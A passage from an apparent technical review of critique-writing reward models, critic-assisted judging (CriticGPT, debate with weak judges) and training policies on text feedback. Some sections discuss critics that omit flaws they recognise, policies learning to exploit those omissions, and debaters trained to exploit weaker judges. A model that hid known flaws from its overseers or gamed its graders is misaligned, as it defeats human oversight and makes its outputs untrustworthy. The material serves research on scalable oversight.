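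Writing critiques takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues report that on MATH their grader matched a scalar one while choosing from 6.4 times fewer solutions (5 instead of 32). But with 32 votes per solution, it has to write 160 critiques, while the scalar model produces 32 quick scores. Comparing every pair in a GRPO group of eight outputs, with eight votes per comparison, takes 224 critiques for one prompt. DeepSeek-GRM can greatly reduce the compute by grading all the answers in one critique. Running the votes in parallel also keeps the delay short but doesn't reduce the total compute. Even so, Liu and colleagues concede that slowness hinders the large-scale use of generative graders in reinforcement learning.

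A single very long critique isn't reliably better. On 300 RewardBench examples, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a 236-billion-parameter grader that had only gone through DeepSeek-GRM's warm-up stage. More recently, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to give a verdict in its first token and to reason in text only when measures of its confidence indicate a need. The model averaged 84.3 across benchmarks and used 22.5% fewer tokens.

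### Scalar and generative graders of similar size

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested tournaments and anchors, report the widest recent comparison in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained their own grader, RM-NLHF, with an outcome reward and also a process reward for critiques that resembled people's. The scores below are average accuracies over seven benchmarks.

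| Grader | Type | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | Scalar | 8 billion | 0.687 |
| RM-NLHF | Generative, outcome and process reward | 7 billion | 0.648 |
| RM-R1 | Generative, outcome reward | 7 billion | 0.576 |
| INF-ORM | Scalar | 70 billion | 0.718 |
| RM-NLHF | Generative, outcome and process reward | 32 billion | 0.730 |
| RM-R1 | Generative, outcome reward | 32 billion | 0.704 |

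Among the small graders, the scalar model clearly wins. Its lead may be larger than the table shows, because the seven scores listed for the small RM-NLHF average 0.634, not the 0.648 shown. Among the large graders, a generative model beats a scalar one more than twice its size. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative graders benefit more from scale.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The models differ in their training data and in the language models they started from. RM-NLHF was trained on 164,000 pairs, some with human critiques that the scalar models were not trained on. Its lead is 1.2 points, and the 32-billion-parameter graders trained on outcome reward alone score below INF-ORM. The ranking also depends on the benchmarks, since RM-R1 had beaten INF-ORM on the tests that Chen and colleagues chose.

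Much of the apparent benefit of scale also existed before training. RM-NLHF's base models scored 0.521 and 0.667 when asked to judge, a gap of about 15 points, wider than the gap between the trained versions. A small model may gain little from writing critiques because it can't yet write good ones. By the same logic, a strong general model may not need special training. GPT-5 scored 0.746 as a judge, above every trained grader in the comparison.

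Parameter counts also leave out the computation used to write the critique. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. On a 1,000-token pair, a 32-billion-parameter grader that writes about 1,200 tokens of reasoning and critique uses as much computation as a 70-billion-parameter scalar model. It also takes longer, because it must write those tokens one after another.

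### Whether the critique is decoration

Sceptics suspect that the grader reaches a verdict while reading the outputs and then writes a critique to fit it. If so, the extra computation would do little except make the grading look careful.

Some evidence suggests that a grader's verdict may not depend much on its critique. Liu and colleagues found that Critique-out-Loud's scores barely varied from sample to sample, even when its critiques changed a lot. In Mahan and colleagues' study, a control grader that wrote no critiques matched the critique-writing grader on familiar data. Wang and colleagues found that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts, even from leading models, came with flawed critiques.

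Critiques written to justify a known answer are the clearest case of critiques that don't inform the verdict. Mahan and colleagues trained a grader on such critiques, and it matched the DPO version on data similar to its training data but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. They suspect that the critiques were too unlike the model's own writing. RM-R1's worked examples also justify known answers, which is one reason to doubt that its first training stage would be enough without the reinforcement learning that follows.

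Other experiments show that the text can change the verdict. Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested an ordinary Gemma-2-27B on difficult chat comparisons. It scored 59.1% with no principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o that had led to correct verdicts. The last figure may be too high, because principles selected by their verdicts could contain hints of the answer. The 64.0% figure doesn't have this problem, although GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles. Leaving the principles out of DeepSeek-GRM lowered its average score from 69.9 to 67.5.

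Rewarding better reasons also appears to produce a more useful grader. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared two graders of the same size, one trained on outcome reward alone and the other also rewarded for the consistency of its reasons. A policy trained with the second grader did 7% better on creative writing. This gain doesn't prove that the verdict depends on the critique, because the same parameters produce both. A more direct test would change one claim in a critique, such as the month of the council's vote, and see whether the verdict changed. *EnGRICH* (2026) measures the quality of critiques separately from their verdicts, by matching their claims against a checklist drawn from human feedback on the same pair.

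## The case for critiques as help to a weaker judge

A grader that writes its own critique can report only the flaws it can find. This is a problem when the policy is more capable than the grader, as when a model writes programs that few annotators could have written. Another approach is to have a capable model, the critic, look for flaws while a weaker judge gives the verdict. Supporters argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. To find the error in Summary B of the council article, a reader has to compare every detail with the article, but a reader who has seen the remark "B puts the vote in May; the article has March" only has to check one date.

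Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, explain the argument with an analogy to computational complexity, taken from the 2018 proposal for AI debate by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, however long the solutions take to find. A model that learns by copying people can solve only the problems that people can solve, while a model that learns from people's grades can also solve problems whose solutions people can only check. With a critic's help, people could grade answers that they can't check unaided, by rejecting any answer to which the critic raises an objection that they recognise as valid.

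This demands a lot of the critic. One valid objection is enough to reject an answer, but accepting an answer is safe only if no valid objection exists, and the judge knows only that the critic didn't raise one. The premise can also fail. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, judging a plan to solve climate change may depend on economic questions that are no easier to settle than the original one.

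### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI collected over 6,000 questions and summaries on more than 2,000 passages from stories, Wikipedia and other websites. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. People also wrote critiques of the models' summaries, judged whether model-written critiques were valid and helpful, and revised summaries in response to critiques. The models learned by imitating all of these examples, without reinforcement learning. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is the video game Minecraft.

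In the main experiment, people listed every flaw they could find in a summary of a long passage, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the best model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the same model, from people doing their best, and from people who had planted a hard-to-spot flaw.

People who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They found flaws in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but people also found more major errors and more factual mistakes.

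A longer list of critiques isn't necessarily better, and people edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so they might have been accepting whatever the model suggested. The people who planted flaws in the summaries had written down what was wrong, which makes it possible to check whether readers found it. Unassisted readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and assisted readers found it 45% of the time. The people who planted the flaws also judged 71% of the assisted readers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted readers. Assistance raised the number of valid critiques per summary from 0.62 to 0.96 and hardly changed the proportion of critiques that were wrong.

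This is good evidence that critiques help people notice flaws. It is weaker evidence about judges who couldn't do the task without critiques, since the task took people ten minutes at most and the critic had learned from the same pool of annotators. Saunders and colleagues had first tried to help people choose the better of two summaries. Critiques written by people made those choices more accurate, measured against the combined judgment of five other people, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise.

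### Flaws that a model recognises but does not state

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model by measuring the quality of the answers that each one yields:

- **Producing:** the model writes one answer.
- **Recognising:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it predicts is less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Explaining:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person keeps the answer with the less serious valid flaw.

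Recognising and explaining both gave better answers than producing alone, except on tasks that the model couldn't do at all. On summaries, recognising also beat explaining, which suggests that the model had information about quality that its critiques left out. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between recognising and explaining did not shrink. Among the artificial tasks, recognising was ahead on logic puzzles. Explaining was ahead on addition and reading comprehension, perhaps because the experiment discarded invalid critiques.

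Unstated flaws matter because the judge depends on the critic to mention them. Suppose a critic's internal computations mark a program as probably unsafe, but its critique discusses only the variable names. The judge checks those remarks, finds them trivial and accepts the program. If the verdict is used as a reward, the policy learns to write programs with the kinds of flaws the critic leaves out. Its outputs look better and better to the judge, and the critiques don't reveal the problem.

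A developer could skip the critique and use the model's own prediction of flaws as the reward. But models learn to predict flaws from people's labels, and people can't label what they overlook. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. A grader trained on labels would learn to approve code that contains it. A critic might still report the vulnerability if it can predict that a person would accept the explanation after seeing it.

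Their own data don't yet show this advantage. The model was better at telling an honest summary from a misleading one when it predicted flaws directly than when it rated its best critique, however many critiques it wrote. Some of the cues it used may have been impossible to put in a useful critique. For example, it could have identified an annotator by writing style and predicted flaws because that person's summaries tended to be poor.

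### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code, with larger models and reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, quotes passages from a program and comments on the problems in each. Rewarding such a critic is difficult when nobody knows what bugs a program contains, so they planted some:

1. Contractors edited programs written by ChatGPT to add subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, they checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.
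2. They ranked four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from their own descriptions. They also rated whether each critique caught the bug, missed other serious problems, invented a problem or made a trivial complaint.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings.
4. CriticGPT trained against that reward model with PPO.

The planted bugs made the rankings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

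The comparison group consisted of contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT without the special training caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported more problems that were trivial or didn't exist. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only in the directory "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged that a similarly named directory, such as "/safedir2", would pass. It also flagged that the program opened files only for reading and might disappoint users who wanted to write to them, although nobody had asked for write access.

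Longer critiques catch more bugs and contain more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance with a search that generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + w × number of passages criticised

A larger w favours longer critiques. The paper does not establish which w is best for training a policy, because that would require a separate round of data collection and training for each value.

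Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Their reviews covered serious problems about as fully as CriticGPT's did and contained fewer invented or trivial complaints, though still more than reviews contractors wrote alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search for longer critiques, on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of the data was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the output with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases the critique led that person to lower the rating substantially. Second annotators without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" outputs. The difference is impressive, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% covers only outputs in which the critic had reported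 a problem. Some reviewers may also have believed a false alarm.

In a more direct experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem would pass its tests. Critiques from an early model did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to obtain each pair but only one critique per solution. This experiment and the trial with pairs of summaries both measured the judge's verdict rather than the number of flaws found, and a model's critiques did not clearly help in either.

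### When the judge is a weaker model

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured verdicts directly, with a model as the judge. A stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the judge reads only the proposer's case. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acts as critic and argues that the solution is right or wrong, whichever it believes. The tasks were 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, each with one right answer. At least on the puzzles, the judges were much worse solvers than the proposers. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of them, while its proposer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%.

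The results use macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each score depends on how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict and how often it gives that verdict when it should. A judge that accepted every answer could have high accuracy if most answers were right, but it would score zero on "incorrect".

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic (points) | Verdicts that accept a wrong answer, without and with a critic |
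|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0%, 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3%, 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7%, 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5%, 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3%, 14.9% |

The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. Elasky and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the critic in those pairings was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it read the solution alone. Second, the judges checked less themselves. With one advocate, gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 82% of its correct verdicts, but with a critic present it did so in only 31%. In one case, the critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the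 program had a special case for zero and accepted it with 99% confidence. The study can't show which explanation matters more, because it covered only five pairings and both problems occurred in the same two. The figures on checking also come from a model that read the transcripts, and no human spot-checked them.

The gain from adding a critic is smaller when the judge is stronger. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the 122-billion-parameter model as judge cut the gain from 14.0 points to 3.3, and simplifying the smaller judge's instructions cut it to 7.3. Both changes improved the judge's performance with the proposer alone but left its performance with the critic about the same. This fits the argument that critiques help weaker judges, but it also means that part of the original 14-point gain came from a poor prompt.

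Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening message. In the three pairings that gained, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later exchanges on 94% to 99% of tasks. In the two Qwen pairings on code, a second advocate with its own solution did not work as well as a critic, and it made the smaller judge worse.

### Why accepting wrong answers is the costlier error

Elasky and colleagues tested each of the five pairings in four formats, including versions in which the judge saw only the solution or only the solution and the critic's opening. In 14 of these 20 settings, at least 70% of the judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted, even though most solutions were right. In the first pairing, about a quarter of the solutions were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly three in five of those with one advocate and one in three with a critic.

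When a judge's verdicts are used as rewards, accepting a wrong solution trains the policy to repeat the error. Suppose the policy writes eight wrong solutions to a problem and the judge accepts one. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, GRPO gives the accepted solution an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. The policy then writes more solutions like the accepted one, and the judge will probably accept those too. If the judge had rejected all eight, they would not have changed the policy.

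Elasky and colleagues describe a mistaken rejection as only withholding reward from a good answer. In GRPO it also makes that answer less likely. If all eight solutions in a group are right and one is rejected, the rejected one gets an advantage of −2.6. The other seven become more likely, so the policy still moves towards right answers. Mistaken rejections are more serious on hard problems, where the rejected solution may be the only right one in its group.

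### Whether a persuasive critic misleads the judge

A weak judge may find it hard to tell a valid objection from a convincing false one. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that a misleading critique of a good output might look just like a good critique of a poor one. In the debate study, critics rejected correct solutions in 3% to 11% of programming tasks, though in fewer than 2% of puzzles. One critic traced a correct program step by step but skipped a line that updated a counter, so it concluded that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace.

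Other experiments show how easily plausible text changes a model's verdict. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were right, with and without a supporting explanation. An ordinary explanation cut the average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right ones, so the judges became more lenient without clearly getting better or worse at telling the two apart. Generic text that offered no specific support did not have this effect. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models were more likely to give up their answer when a rebuttal contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct, though they kept right answers more often than wrong ones.

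The usual reply is that an opponent can expose a misleading argument, and experiments with one advocate partly support this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with one advocate than with a debate. The advocate in these studies had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes a lone advocate unusually misleading. Elasky and colleagues removed this requirement by letting the proposer defend its own solution, and three of their five judges still did better with a critic.

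People may benefit from debate more reliably than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a group that read a single advocate instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was still modest. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance.

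The weakest judges may find an adversarial exchange too hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The collaborative format helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges about 3% worse. The test used one pair of advising models.

Most of this evidence concerns a critic correcting an advocate, and it does not show that anyone corrects a critic who is wrong. The proposer's rebuttal should do that, but rebuttals made almost no difference in the debate study. Even so, the critics there did little harm. Adding one did not increase the share of right answers that the judge rejected in any of the five pairings, and in most it reduced it. Those critics were free to agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained them to win. A critic rewarded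 for persuading the judge would have a reason to invent convincing flaws. Carro and colleagues cite an early sign of that risk from Wells and colleagues, who found that training debaters against a weaker model judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues also cite a more encouraging result from Kenton and colleagues, who found that training by debate led to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary AI feedback did.

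## The case for training the model on the critique itself

When a critique only improves a score or informs a judge, the policy receives just a number, which doesn't show that Summary B of the council article has the wrong month. Supporters of training on critiques want the policy to learn from the critic's remark about the date as well.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect training the model on the critique itself to help most on hard problems. When every attempt fails, GRPO has no differences in score to learn from, but a critique can still explain what went wrong in each attempt. A complete solution would teach the policy even more, but someone has to write it, and for the strongest models there may be no better model to do so. The paper describes text feedback as a middle ground, more informative than a score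 and easier to obtain than a demonstration.

The methods differ in how much of the critique's content the policy learns. Most use the critique to obtain a revised output and then train on the revision, so the policy learns the correction without the explanation. Others use the critique to reassess each token of the original output. The most literal approach trains the policy to predict the critique word for word.

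### Imitating a revision

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, introduced the basic procedure, using summaries of posts from the website Reddit:

1. InstructGPT wrote a summary, and the researchers wrote a critique of it.
2. InstructGPT read the post, the summary and the critique, and wrote 20 revisions.
3. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, picked the revision closest to the critique.
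4. GPT-3 learned to write the chosen revision from the post alone.

After training on 100 such revisions, GPT-3 wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% after training on the unrevised summaries. The test covered only 100 posts, and the human summaries were those Reddit users had written for their own posts.

The procedure needs a model that can act on a critique. When Scheurer and colleagues told GPT-3 models to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The next largest did so 8.7% of the time.

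A larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), found weaker results. Hired annotators wrote 5,000 critiques, each about a summary's most important shortcoming. This time, picking the revision most similar to the critique worked no better than picking one at random. The researchers' own earlier critiques had often described what the summary should say, whereas the annotators' critiques were more varied. Asking a language model which revision best incorporated the critique worked slightly better, beating a random choice 56% of the time. Picking the longest revision beat a random choice 65% of the time, but the researchers kept the model's judgment as the more general method.

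Evaluators preferred newly commissioned human summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time. The trained models' summaries usually lost to these new ones.

| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following model, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on that model's unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions | 31.3% |
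| GPT-3 trained on revisions, best of 64 chosen by a reward model | 50.8% |

The model trained on revisions outperformed the one trained on human summaries by about the size of the statistical error. The reward model in the last row was trained on comparisons by the same annotators. Using it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model without fine-tuning beat every fine-tuned model, including the one trained on revisions. In this study, comparisons alone therefore did better than critiques alone, though they required generating 64 summaries for each one used, and combining comparisons with critiques did best.

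Part of the benefit came from revising alone. When the model revised its summary without seeing a critique, evaluators preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. With the critique, they preferred it 63.9% of the time, or 69.1% if the model also selected the best of five revisions. The critique had a clearer effect on what the model changed. Revisions fixed the main problem raised in the critique 49.6% of the time when the model had seen it, compared with 30.8% when it had not.

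### Revisions inside reinforcement learning

Imitation doesn't use failed revisions, and it stops when the collected critiques run out. Critique-GRPO instead produces critiques and revisions during reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They are a different group from the one that built the generative verifiers.

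Zhang and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on eight times as many problems did not help, and the model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. They gave the model one of three kinds of critique of those failed attempts and asked it to try again.

| Critique | Revisions that were correct | Questions with a correct revision |
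|---|---|---|
| States that the solution is incorrect | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| Also gives the right final answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Examines the solution step by step | 36.5% | 55.4% |

Supplying the answer made no difference, even though the model could have copied it. The step-by-step critiques helped with more than half of the questions, although only 60% of the critiques were valid. A model wrote them, and a capable critic can reveal much of a solution while explaining an error.

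Critique-GRPO turns these revisions into training signal. The policy answers a question several times. If every answer is wrong, the policy revises each one using a critique, and Critique-GRPO adds a sample of the revisions to the group of original answers, choosing correct revisions first. Suppose the group contains four wrong answers and one correct revision. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.2. Critique-GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.8 and each wrong answer gets −0.2. The policy learns to give the revised solution in response to the original question, with no critique in the prompt. Critique-GRPO also strengthens the update for tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, since it has yet to learn those.

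The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Dr. GRPO is GRPO without its normalising terms.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitating correct revisions | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, with the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
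| Critique-GRPO, step by step | 47.1 | 68.3 |

GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques, but Qwen3-8B reached 68.1 with critiques of its own, so the gain does not require a stronger critic.

How much of the gain comes from the content of the critiques is less clear. Feedback that says only "incorrect" accounts for almost half of the smaller model's improvement over Dr. GRPO. When Zhang and colleagues added the method's components one at a time, the average score rose by 0.6 points with a randomly chosen revision, another 0.7 with better revisions, and another 3.1 with extra weight on improbable tokens. More than half of the total 4.4-point lead over Dr. GRPO comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, of which Critique-GRPO solved nine more than Dr. GRPO.

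*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit in its own test of Critique-GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, Critique-GRPO averaged 57.0 on three sets of competition problems, and GRPO averaged 57.2. The mathematical critiques in this test relied on the known answer and did not examine each step, which may partly explain the smaller benefit.

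Their own method, GOLF, puts all the failed attempts at a question into one prompt, along with their critiques, and asks the policy for a new solution. The policy can then combine, for example, the right approach from one attempt with the correct arithmetic from another. If every original attempt failed, GOLF replaces one of them with a successful revision. It also rewards the policy for revising well, so that later revisions improve. GOLF raised the average on the same competition problems to 60.3. Removing the critiques lowered mathematical performance by 4.9%, and removing the other attempts lowered it by 6.6%. The critiques mattered more on open-ended chat and writing, where removing them lowered performance by 18.9%, compared with 12.2% for removing the other attempts.

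GOLF also averaged 50.2 across chat and writing benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 40.9 for Critique-GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, the lead was 2.3 points. Almost half of the Llama lead comes from one length-adjusted win rate of 69.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.7% improvement that Huang and colleagues report elsewhere for the same measure. They describe GOLF as 2.2 times as sample-efficient as training on scores alone, but they count training steps, and a GOLF step includes writing revisions.

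### Reassessing the original attempt

A revision may change much more than the critique asked for. If the policy rewrites Summary B from scratch, the update reinforces every new phrase along with the corrected month. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid this by having the policy reread its original output with the feedback in view. Their method, SDPO, compares the probability of each token with and without the feedback:

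advantage of a token = log [P(token | prompt, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)]

Suppose the policy gave "May" a probability of 0.6 when it wrote B, and gives it 0.1 after reading feedback that the article has March. The advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. The words "seven to four" are as probable as before, so their advantage is close to zero. SDPO also calculates the advantage of likely alternatives at each position, so "March" gets a positive advantage. The model with feedback serves as the teacher for the same model without it. Training holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during each update, because otherwise it could close the gap between the two by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

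SDPO makes another pass over existing text and needs no extra generation. *MulFeRL* (2026), which generates new answers from verbal feedback over several turns, includes SDPO as a baseline.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. To separate the value of the feedback from that of token-level credit, they averaged SDPO's advantages over each output, so that every token in it got the same advantage, as in GRPO. Accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's.

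The method depends on how well the model can interpret its own mistakes. SDPO improved only slightly on GRPO with small Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Mixing in GRPO's advantage estimates helped the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one. The teacher also has to change slowly. Training eventually collapsed when the teacher copied the policy after each update, but worked well when the teacher was a slow-moving average of the policy.

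### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues tested training on a revision and training on the full critique, using the same models and tasks for both. They assume that critiques are available only during training, since users want a good first answer. The policy answers a prompt, reads a critique and answers again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns tends to improve the second answer but not the first, because the policy can learn to rely on the critique.

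Their first method, self-distillation, trains the policy to give the second answer straight away. Each second answer has the weight

A = reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers

How much the policy learns from critiques depends on which average reward is subtracted. Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and critiques make all eight second answers right. GRPO would subtract the second answers' average, which gives each of them a weight of zero, so the policy would learn nothing just when the critiques work best. Subtracting the first answers' average of 0.25 instead gives each second answer a weight of +0.75. The update then fades only when the policy can answer correctly without the critique.

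The policy wrote the second answers with the critique in its prompt but is being trained to produce them without it. An exact correction for this mismatch would multiply each update by the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio is extremely unstable for long answers. If each of 200 tokens is 10% less probable without the critique, the ratio is less than one in a billion. Song and colleagues drop the correction and accept some bias, which worked better in their tests than limiting the ratio.

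The second method, feedback modeling, adds a loss for predicting the critique from the prompt and the policy's answer:

loss = −log P(critique | prompt, answer)

The policy learns to predict every word of the critique. Song and colleagues argue that this can improve its answers, even though it never practises the corrected answer at this stage, because the same internal representations serve both tasks. To write "this path uses a road that does not exist", the policy has to represent which roads exist, and it can use that knowledge when it looks for a path. Critiques also provide a training signal when successes are rare. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, reward-based training needs on the order of a thousand attempts to estimate a useful direction, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique to predict.

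A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the critiques, and the policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The results are for first answers, without critiques. Scores for the two writing tests run from 1 to 10, and the others are percentages.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
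| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024, trained on DeepMath | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were modest in mathematics and very large on puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training problems. Keeping more of the critique helped with puzzles and most mathematics but not with writing, where self-distillation did better.

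Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critiques may have helped by giving hints rather than by criticizing, since the critic was far larger than the policy and could probably solve many of the puzzles. Imitating only the correct second answers, much as Scheurer and colleagues had done, also did worse than self-distillation.

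A policy trained with feedback modeling learns to write critiques, so it can also criticise and revise its own answers after training. Its accuracy on logic puzzles and mathematics rose over several rounds of revision before levelling off.

### When words need fewer trials than scores

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that sees only text feedback, never the reward. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses about the task, each of which specifies how good every possible attempt is, and discards those that conflict with the feedback. The difficulty of a task depends on its *transfer eluder dimension*, which is the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which the quality of each attempt can't be determined from feedback on the earlier ones.

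Their main example is a solution with L steps and S options at each step, where only one sequence is correct. The last column uses S = 10 and L = 5 and ignores constant factors.

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S to the power L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
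| The full solution | Constant | 1 |

Telling the learner only that its answer is wrong rules out just one of the 100,000 possible sequences of steps. If the learner knows which step went wrong first, it can work out one step at a time, trying at most ten options for each. If it also gets the correction, it doesn't have to search for the right option. Zhang and colleagues use this analysis to explain why step-by-step critiques led to correct answers on so many more of the previously failed questions than the word "incorrect" did.

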